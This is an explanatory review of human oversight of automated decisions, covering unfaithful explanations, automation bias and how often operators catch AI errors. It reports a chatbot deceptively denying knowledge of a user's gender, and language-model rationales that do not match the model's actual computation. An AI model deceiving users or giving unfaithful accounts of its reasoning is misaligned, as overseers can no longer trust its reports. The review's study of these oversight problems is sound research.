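# Human review of automated decisions: how operator feedback detects and corrects inaccurate explanations

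## What operators review, and three ways an explanation can be wrong

In human review of automated decisions, a person (the operator) checks what a computer system proposes (the recommendation), usually before it takes effect. Lenders use human review for credit applications, hospitals for scans and welfare offices for benefit claims. Many of these systems also show a reason for each recommendation (the explanation), so the operator has both to check. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, says an operator needs proper training to supervise the system and enough authority to override it.

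The review runs in a loop. The system shows a recommendation and an explanation. The operator accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation, and in some systems also marks what is wrong with the explanation. Developers use those corrections to change the model, which then handles the next cases. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early working version, an email sorter called EluciDebug. It showed users which words pushed a message towards "work" or "personal", and how strongly, and let them raise or lower each word's weight. With an ordinary email sorter, a user can report that a colleague's message about baseball is personal, but cannot choose which words the model uses.

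Unlike most systems, EluciDebug used a model so simple that the weights on the screen were the model's own. For a more complex model, separate software or a language model often generates the explanation, and nothing guarantees that it matches what the complex model did.

### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. For example, a hypothetical lender's model might score applicants between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.62. For an applicant who scores 0.41, the attribution might be −0.15 for employment history, −0.08 for existing debt and +0.02 for salary, which add up to the −0.21 difference from the average. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, describes two common ways to get such scores. SHAP uses game theory, treating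 the inputs as players in a team and the model's output as a payoff to divide among them. LIME runs the model on inputs close to the case at hand, fits a much simpler model to the outputs, and takes the scores from the simpler model.

For images, the software colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the classification, and the operator sees a highlighted region. This can show that the model relies on a watermark and hardly at all on the object.

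Other systems show similar examples, which are past cases that the model processes in a similar way to the present one. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for bird identification, showing each photograph next to the three training images whose internal features in the model most resembled its own.

Another kind of explanation is the written rationale, which a system can produce before, after or together with its answer (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). Chain of thought, the step-by-step working that many language models print, comes before the answer, so it is easy to mistake for a record of the computation. *State over Tokens* (2025) cautions that the text can give valid steps to the answer that are not the steps the model took.

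### One declined loan

Suppose a lender's model recommends declining an applicant and the explanation is "short employment history". Three different things could be wrong with it.

**The explanation is unfaithful** if the model actually relied on the applicant's postcode. The lender's explanation would then contain both errors named in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). A spurious attribution credits an input that had no influence, and a critical omission leaves out one that did.

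If the applicant really has spent only seven months in the job, the statement is true and any loan officer would find it sensible, but it is still unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an objectively correct explanation can misdescribe a model that reached the same conclusion in a different way. Operators can't detect this from the case file or their lending experience. They need access to the model, or a colleague who has it. That person can change the employment field to nine years, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model still declines the application, then repeat the test by changing only the postcode. Real tests are more elaborate and have problems of their own. A check of this sort exposed a problem with an explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In a dilemma about whether a vehicle should swerve, the explanation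 appealed to a general preference for staying on course, but the model's choice in a related case went against that preference.

The best evidence among these studies suggests that even a careful operator would struggle to spot the problem just by reading. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 participants read reasoning text from language models and tried to identify which parts causally depended on which. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and no participant reached 50%. Even when a substantial majority agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time. Judging whether a stated reason was the real one is a slightly different task, but it is hard to see why it would be easier from the text alone.

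**The explanation reports a wrong reason** if the model relied on the postcode and the explanation names it. The explanation is accurate, and the fault lies in the model. The postcode may be a shortcut, an input that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. People in that district defaulted more often in the past, but the lender can infer little from that about whether this person will repay. An operator needs to know something about lending, and probably about discrimination law too, to object. A new recruit might well think it reasonable to consider the postcode.

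*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) provides a likely example of wrong reasons in written form. Language models sat a graduate economics exam in which some questions contained a planted red herring. The red herring sharply reduced accuracy, but the working looked as orderly as before. The final answer followed from the reasoning shown in 84.6% of cases with the red herring and 85.9% without it. The paper concludes that the models were faithfully reporting a diverted line of reasoning. That goes somewhat further than the measurement, which shows that the text is coherent but not that it matches the computation. Either way, a reviewer could not have detected the error from the neatness of the working and would have needed to know the economics.

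Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Back*, suggest that such an expert might accept the output but object that "this is not the right reason for it". They assume the explanation software has already ensured that the explanation matches the model. If the attribution is unfaithful, the expert is correcting a reason the model never used, and the model still relies on the postcode.

**The explanation has false content** if the applicant has nine years in the job. Of the three faults, this is the one operators are best placed to find, since the employer's letter is in the file. But finding the error doesn't show what caused it. A data feed may have turned 9 into 0.9, and the model relied on the wrong figure. In that case the explanation is false but faithful to what the model used, and the remedy is to fix the record. Or the model may have relied on the postcode, and the software that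 writes the rationales filled in a stock phrase. That explanation is both false and unfaithful, and fixing the employment record wouldn't help.

Operators can't always detect even false content from the case file alone. In the bird study, one explanation described a Cerulean Warbler with a grey head, which the species does not have. Morrison and colleagues checked such statements against an ornithological guide. An operator without a guide would need to know what the species looks like.

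### The official definition

"Explanation Accuracy" is one of the four principles in NIST's report NISTIR 8312. An explanation meets this principle if it "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output", "accurately reflects the system's process", or does both. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment was correct. They also allow simplification, because a short explanation for a lay reader will omit detail that an engineer would want.

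This test is narrower than what most people would mean by an accurate explanation, because it checks only whether the explanation names what the model relied on. If the model relied on the postcode, "short employment history" fails and "postcode" passes. "Short employment history" would also pass for the nine-year employee whose record was corrupted before it reached the model, as long as the model relied on the corrupted figure.

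American credit rules make much the same distinction. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's official commentary on notices to credit applicants, requires that the reasons for a denial "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender using a credit scoring system may not leave out a principal reason, and must disclose the actual reason (for example, "age of automobile") even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. A lender who declined an applicant because of their postcode but wrote "short employment history" would therefore break this rule. Other rules determine whether a lender may lawfully decline anyone because of their postcode.

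Researchers mostly use "faithfulness" for what NIST calls explanation accuracy, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and believes that the explanation beside it shows how the model reached that prediction.

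### Right answers with wrong explanations

Since the recommendation and the explanation can each be right or wrong, there are four combinations. In the table, a "right" explanation is one with none of the three faults.

| Recommendation | Explanation | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The applicant has unmanageable debts; the model relied on them and the explanation names them. |
| Right | Wrong | The applicant has unmanageable debts; the model relied on the postcode and the explanation is "short employment history". |
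| Wrong | Right | The applicant is seven months into a job but has ample savings; the model gave the seven months too much weight, and the explanation names them. |
| Wrong | Wrong | The applicant is creditworthy, with nine years in the job; the explanation is "short employment history". |

Morrison and colleagues based their experiment on this grid and showed each participant three birds from each combination. They noted that few earlier studies had allowed for a wrong explanation alongside correct advice.

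The case in the second row is the easiest to miss, because an operator who looks at the debts and agrees with the decline has no reason to question the explanation. A wrong recommendation gives the operator something to disagree with, and in the last row the employer's letter also contradicts the explanation.

Bad explanations may also accompany correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones, because decent systems are right most of the time. Morrison and colleagues chose their birds from a pool of 1,864 test images, of which the model had identified 1,609 correctly. In a hypothetical example, a lender's model makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 900 right. If its explanations are wrong for 10% of the correct recommendations and 40% of the incorrect ones, 90 bad explanations accompany correct recommendations and 40 accompany incorrect ones.

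Some evidence suggests that bad reasoning is harder to detect when the answer is correct, but it comes from software checkers, not human operators. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on competition mathematics solutions in which people had already labelled the reasoning errors. The model detected 93.5% of these errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. It is not known whether loan officers show a gap of that size.

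A model that correctly declines one applicant, but does so because of a postcode, will later use the same reason to decline someone it should approve, and the applicant with the debts gets a letter citing a work history that played no part in the decision.

### Counting what operators catch

Operators can err by accepting wrong recommendations or rejecting correct ones. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), contrasts it with aversion bias, the habit of rejecting the system's suggestions on principle, and warns that human intervention can make results worse. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that operators detect. A wrongful override occurs when an operator replaces a correct recommendation with an incorrect one.

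The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that organisations track the error detection rate and the override frequency. The override frequency means little without the error detection rate. Suppose 20 of 200 loan recommendations are wrong. Operators reverse 12 of the wrong ones, an error detection rate of 60%, and 9 of the 180 correct ones, so the number of correct decisions rises only from 180 to 183. The override frequency is 10.5%, and it would be the same if operators had reversed 21 recommendations at random.

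In credit scoring, even these counts are unreliable because, as the EDPS points out, operators often have no natural baseline for judging a decision. A lender doesn't find out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

All of these figures concern recommendations. When an operator approves the sound decline with the false reason attached, the log records a correct acceptance, and neither the catch rate nor the override frequency changes. The lender needs a separate catch rate for explanations, and to calculate it, the lender must first know which explanations were wrong. It can find false content by checking the files, but finding unfaithful explanations requires testing the model.

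## How often operators catch wrong recommendations

Lenders rarely learn which of their recommendations were wrong, so researchers plant errors or use cases with known answers, then count how many errors people correct. In recent experiments, people corrected roughly a fifth to two-thirds of the errors. The share depends on the task, the reviewers' experience, and the denominator the researchers used.

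### Radiologists and planted suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard code for what a breast image shows. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

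Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience clearly helped, but the very experienced group had only five members, against 11 in each of the others, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Across all 27 readers, accuracy on mammograms with wrong suggestions averaged about 27%.

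The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged not measuring how the radiologists performed without AI. Some of the 12 misleading cases may have been hard to begin with, but difficulty alone is very unlikely to explain a drop of 60 points. The figures may also understate how often the radiologists sensed a problem, because they could reject the suggested category and then pick another wrong one.

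Another mammography study looked at cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Radiologists also spent less time looking at those cases, so the incorrect output seems to have affected where they looked as well as what they concluded.

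Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to keep wrong recommendations from misleading them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy.

### Seven per cent of what?

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure in pathology, an automation bias rate of 7%. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with predictions from a working AI model. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one type of DNA test requires. The 7% represents 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, in which an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of 25%, where the AI's prediction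 also lay.

The 93% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so it isn't the share of the AI's errors that the experts caught. The radiologists would also look better if their mistakes were measured against all readings. Inexperienced readers got about 80% of the misleading mammograms wrong, but only 12 of the 40 mammograms were misleading, so those mistakes make up 24% of all their readings. The pathology count also leaves out experts who were already wrong before they saw the AI's prediction.

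Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates vary widely on this task, and no comparison group repeated the images without the AI's help. An expert who said 27% the first time might well have said 23% two weeks later without it.

There is stronger evidence that the AI's predictions influenced the experts' estimates. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The researchers added a ten-second countdown for half the images. This didn't change the number of harmful reversals (19 of 280 both with and without it), but it increased the average error in those estimates from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points.

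Even so, the AI made the experts more accurate overall. Without the countdown, their average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7.

### Doctors whose AI stopped working

A system can also deteriorate after working well for a long time. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system for each sound. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. They edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, followed by six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten.

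Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they disagreed with the AI. They therefore caught 58.3% of the wrong recommendations, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes operators think for themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but it did not improve overall accuracy. In the last block, when the AI was at its worst, participants who had answered first scored 52.1%, and those who saw the recommendation straight away scored 64.6%. Cognitive forcing has had better results in other experiments.

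The accuracy of the forced first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so these participants could still classify the sounds. They went wrong by abandoning correct answers after seeing the recommendation. Their confidence in their first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

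Few participants noticed that the system had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned it afterwards, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. A hospital that relied on its doctors to report such a failure would not have heard from most of them.

In the last block, the researchers deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning, so it is hard to tell how much of the final drop came from the wrong recommendations and how much from the mismatch. The decline was also very rapid, over 40 cases in a fixed order, and participants had no patient to examine. A real fault might be subtler, and a busy clinic would have more distractions.

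### How overall accuracy can hide a falling catch rate

Schlicker and colleagues could see the problem because they had made the AI fail. When a system is usually right, operators can get much worse at correcting its errors while their overall accuracy hardly changes.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest numbers. In the study, 416 online raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items with reference answers. Many of the tasks resembled checking AI systems, such as deciding whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three raters judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The human answer for an item was the majority answer of its three raters.

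Let H = 1 when the human answer is right and A = 1 when the AI's own answer is right, with 0 for wrong. Shi and colleagues define:

- **Opportunity**, Ω = Pr(H = 1, A = 0): the share of all items on which the human answer would correct an AI error.
- **Risk**, R = Pr(H = 0, A = 1): the share of all items on which the human answer would replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one.
- **Accuracy when the AI is wrong**, q₀ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 0), and **accuracy when the AI is right**, q₁ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 1).

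Opportunity and risk are shares of all items, while q₀ is a share of the AI's errors and so comes closest to a catch rate. (Raters without help never saw the AI's answer. For them, q₀ measures how well they could have corrected it.)

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of items. Raters without help were right on 12.7% of items where Sonnet was wrong, and wrong on 15.5% where Sonnet was right. Starting from Sonnet's accuracy, adding what only the humans got right and subtracting what only Sonnet got right gives the humans' accuracy:

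65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5 = 62.5%

Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, and 12.7 divided by 34.7 is about 36.6%. Shi and colleagues report q₀ as 36.7%, and the difference is due to rounding.

One form of assistance showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong but rose by 7.3 percentage points on the items it got right, so overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

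| | Items | Right without help | Right with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All items | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

With suggestions on the screen, the human answers moved towards Sonnet's in both rows, which gained 48 correct answers and lost 56. The 7.3-point rise nearly offset the 16.1-point fall because it applied to almost twice as many items.

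The more accurate the system, the easier it is to miss the fall. Overall accuracy is an average of q₁ and q₀, weighted by how often the AI is right and wrong:

Pr(H = 1) = Pr(A = 1) × q₁ + Pr(A = 0) × q₀

If the AI were right 90% of the time, a rise of only 1.8 points in human accuracy on its correct answers would offset the same 16-point fall on its errors, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

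In the other form of assistance, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split each task into sub-questions and answered the ones it was confident about, leaving the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, which concealed a fall from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items Gemini got wrong. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had answered 96% of the sub-questions, so the raters had little to do except approve its work.

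Shi and colleagues describe these as "observational condition comparisons, not identified causal effects of assistance". They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. In addition, "Sonnet wrong" refers to the answer Sonnet gave by itself, which did not always match the advice the rater saw. On one set of factual questions, the standalone model could search the web but the assistant could not. Accuracy with Sonnet's suggestions fell by 26.3 points on that set, probably in part because the advice was worse.

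Such differences make it harder to explain the whole pattern, because both kinds of assistance had similar results with different models. On detailed plans that a household robot ought to refuse, raters were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions, and 84.9% with Gemini's sub-questions. Without help, the raters had been a useful safeguard on this task. In one group of household tasks, they refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe ones that they accepted.

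In one deception item, a chatbot told a user that they were "statistically less likely" to have an eating disorder, which presumed that the user was male. When the user asked about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information about it. The reference answer was that this reply was deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet suggested both the correct answer and the wrong one, which it considered 95% likely. Two of the three assisted raters chose the wrong answer, although the screen did not show them Sonnet's confidence.

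Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right. On the deception test, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer. These items may well be hard for anyone, but raters could not see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so the rationales probably contributed to the errors.

A vote among three raters also makes human review look better than it would be with a single operator, and a loan application usually gets only one reviewer. On the questions about cultures, the vote without help was right 71% of the time, while individual raters were right 60% of the time.

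### Checks that could not have found the error

Some operators check quite actively and still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a series of Python programming tasks and a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied automatic tests did not detect, and the instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%.

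In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations, but the agent's version ignored refunds. A test with a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each of the 43 misses occurred. In six, the participant ran only the compulsory tests. In 23, the participant did something extra but nonspecific, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, the participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the one present. So in 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never looked for the right risk. In five of the other nine, the participant failed to recognise the defect despite producing a result that exposed it. In the last four, the participant recognised the defect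 but failed to fix it.

A loan officer could easily do the same. Rereading the application form can catch some errors, but not a mistake in the credit record.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Skill also mattered, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%.

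An obvious failure seemed to make participants briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task whose tests had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best. The overall success rate of 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%.

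### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

People also defer to colleagues, but none of the experiments described so far compared this with deference to algorithms. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made that comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an algorithm had. The grade was always wrong. It was too low in the harsh version, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too high in the lenient version, where one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2.

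The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. In the harsh version, the average distance was about 1.4 points when the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 when it came from an algorithm. Goulas and colleagues estimate by regression that the AI label increased the distance by 0.3 points, or 22%, though the raw averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference.

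Accepting the suggested 5 would have left a teacher 3 points off, so teachers under either label corrected only about half of the error on average. That is surprisingly little when someone has already marked every answer. But "fair" here means a simple count of correct answers, and a teacher might reasonably want to deduct more than two points for one bad mistake. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so such views should be about equally common under both. The comparison between labels is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the error.

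It is less clear why teachers let a harsh grade stand more often when it came from an algorithm. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to the algorithm's perceived ability and responsibility. That is hard to reconcile with their own averages, which show teachers rating the algorithm less favourably than the colleague in both versions. The experiment does show that the same wrong advice can be harder to correct when it is labelled as AI, and that this depends on the direction of the error. A lender might want to know whether its staff question generous recommendations more readily than harsh ones.

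### Rejecting good advice

In the mammography experiment, radiologists at every level of experience also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and chose a different category. The inexperienced radiologists' averages imply an accuracy of about 62% on the 40 test mammograms. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70%, since 28 of the 40 were correct.

The same thing happened with the heart sounds while the AI was working well. In the first block, the AI was right in nine of ten cases, and participants averaged 8.1 correct answers. They must have rejected an average of 0.9 to 1.9 of the nine correct recommendations, depending on how many of them caught the AI's one error.

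The pathologists were also cautious, following the AI across the 25% line in only 67 of 560 estimates. In 29 of those, the move corrected their own mistake. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that the experts were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not it was correct.

People can also fail to benefit from correct advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases, some with access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Those with access scored 76%, those without scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. We can't tell from these scores whether the physicians rejected correct answers or never asked the model the right questions.

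Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for judging human oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants did not meet the first standard when the AI was 90% reliable. At lower reliability they met it, but did worse than people working without help. Schlicker and colleagues relate both shortfalls to a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*.

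In the newer results from Shi and colleagues, a perfect referee, who always chose the correct answer when either the humans or Sonnet had it, would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. In general, the gain over the better of the two alone is the smaller of Ω and R. In practice, a referee doesn't know which answer is correct. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data, confidence signals and human-model pairings, using the best available rule in each to choose between the human and AI answers. On average, the chosen answers scored 0.3 points below the better of the two working alone.

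An AI system that is usually right can improve overall results even if operators rarely correct it when it is wrong. Sánchez also covers a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and had 44% less reading to do. In two colonoscopy trials, computer-aided detection raised the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points. These detection rates don't measure how often doctors corrected the system when it was wrong.

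## What wrong explanations do to operators' judgement

A bad explanation might lead an operator to reject a good recommendation, and a convincing explanation can lead an operator to accept a bad one. To measure these effects, researchers have varied both the explanation and the recommendation, or kept the recommendation correct and varied only the explanation.

Nearly all of these experiments used faults that a well-informed reader could find, such as a description that doesn't fit the building in the photograph. None separately tested explanations that were true and sensible but didn't give the model's actual reason, such as "short employment history" for an applicant the model declined because of a postcode.

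### Right answers with bad reasons

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six photographs alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then another six alone. One group received no help. The other three saw the correct style, suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of these, one group got no explanation, one got a correct explanation and one got a wrong explanation. The wrong explanations mentioned features that were visible in the photograph but didn't fit the style named. At the end, everyone described the three styles in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

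| Group (40 people each) | Alone, before | With help | Alone, afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 54% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Style only | 52% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Style and correct explanation | 59% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Style and wrong explanation | 52% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Since the suggested style was always correct, every mistake in the three assisted groups was a wrongful override. People with correct explanations made an average of 0.9 mistakes in twelve photographs, and people with wrong explanations made 1.7, a statistically significant difference. People with no explanation made about 1.5, which was not significantly fewer than the group with wrong explanations. More of the gap seems to come from correct explanations preventing mistakes than from wrong ones causing them.

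The researchers also predicted that wrong explanations would leave people worse at the task once the help stopped. The evidence for this is weak. The group with wrong explanations scored 9 points lower afterwards than the group with correct ones, but the p-value was 0.085, and the researchers accept in the published paper that the data do not support the hypothesis. In their preprint, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) had claimed that the same data, with the same p-value, supported it. The first column of the table, which I rounded from the reported gains, shows another problem.

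The group that would get correct explanations was already about 7 points ahead before anyone had help, so most of the later difference between the groups was there from the start.

The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had read wrong explanations scored about 8 points lower on them than people who had seen only the style. This difference was significant, but their scores were not significantly lower than those of either of the other two groups. They had mostly chosen the right style, yet had learned a poorer account of what defines it. Operators need that kind of knowledge to reject bad explanations, so reading bad ones for months might make their reviews worse. A study with twelve photographs can't show whether it does.

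Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, found a large effect in a much smaller experiment. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles, with answers and explanations from a simulated ChatGPT. Thirteen answers were right, and six of those had misleading explanations. The experiment began with nine right answers in a row to build trust.

The misleading explanations gave an irrelevant reason for the right answer. In one puzzle, the student had to find the word that didn't belong, and the system correctly chose "flowers". The other words were all names of flowers, but the explanation was that they were all colours.

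Students were significantly less accurate on the puzzles with misleading explanations, even though the answer on the screen was right. The reported effect size was 0.79, meaning that an accuracy score picked at random from the well-explained puzzles would be higher than one from the misleadingly explained puzzles about 79% of the time. The two sets contained different puzzles, but the misleadingly explained ones were, if anything, easier. The weakest quarter of students were affected more than the strongest quarter, but with 22 students in total, each quarter had only five or six people.

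Students' confidence did not fall significantly, so they probably didn't realise they were doing worse. Why they abandoned the right answer is less clear. Cabitza and colleagues call this an "XAI halo effect" (XAI means explainable AI), in which a poor explanation lowers people's opinion of the advice. They also suggest that the explanation satisfied the students, who then didn't check the answer. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because a satisfied student would have accepted the right answer.

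In the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, 136 participants identified each bird before they saw the AI's suggestion. When non-experts had chosen the wrong species and the AI suggested the right one, they switched to it 26 percentage points more often if the example pictures were correct than if they were incorrect. With written descriptions, the difference was 3 points and not significant. Non-experts can easily notice a picture of an obviously different bird, but they may not know what colour a warbler's head should be.

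### Wrong answers with convincing reasons

When the AI was wrong, the bird experts did better with incorrect explanations than with correct ones. Morrison and colleagues looked at cases where an expert first identified the bird correctly and then saw a wrong suggestion from the AI. Experts kept their correct answer 57% of the time when the example pictures were incorrect and 29% of the time when the pictures were correct.

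Here, a "correct" explanation was one in which all three pictures showed the species the AI had named, so they supported its answer even though that answer was wrong. In an "incorrect" explanation, at least two of the pictures showed some other species, so an expert could see that they didn't support the answer. The pictures had no labels, and non-experts, who would have had trouble recognising the species, showed no significant difference.

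Some of the incorrect explanations also revealed the right answer. For a photograph of a Tennessee Warbler, the AI suggested an Orange-crowned Warbler but showed three pictures of Tennessee Warblers. The researchers report that when both the suggestion and the explanation were wrong, the pictures did not match the photographed bird in 40% of cases, which implies that they did match in the other 60%. The experts may therefore have been recognising the right bird as much as noticing a contradiction.

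The effect did not carry over to written descriptions. Experts kept their correct answer 9 points more often when the description was correct, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The tone of the explanations also had no significant effect on whether people accepted good suggestions or resisted bad ones. Some explanations contained words like "definitely" and "clearly", others used "might be" or "appears to be", and the rest were neutral. Each person saw only four birds in each tone, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. When asked which tone they would prefer, 31 of the 136 participants said it should depend on how confident the AI was.

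Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for cases where a good explanation leads people to accept bad advice. If developers make the explanations more coherent but leave the recommendations as they are, operators may lose one of the few signs that something is wrong.

### Doctors and explanations

There is little direct evidence that doctors resist bad explanations better than students do, though they might be expected to. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind each one. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the recommended dose, and then with the explanation as well. Their average distance from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 with the recommendation and to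 0.89 with the explanation added, but the second drop was not statistically significant.

For ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanation with a faulty one without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the factors and their scores, so that a large contribution might appear beside a factor that hardly mattered, and experts checked that the results were medically implausible. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in places reversed, especially among the four junior clinicians.

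That fits the results with students, but the evidence is thin. The numbers were small, and the researchers measured benefit with a score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A doctor who noticed that the explanation was nonsense, became less confident and still chose the right dose could score worse, although a hospital would want doctors to respond that way.

The normal explanations in this study also deserve some suspicion. Three specialists had reviewed them over several rounds, and the researchers added rules to make them agree with medical knowledge. In one case, the original explanation treated a patient's rising blood glucose, together with a reduced insulin dose, as a reason to give less insulin. The rules reversed this, but they changed only the explanation software, not the dosing model. If the model had responded wrongly to the glucose readings,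 the corrected explanation would have hidden the error. Clinicians' confidence rose from 7.79 out of 10 with the dose alone to 8.49 with the explanation.

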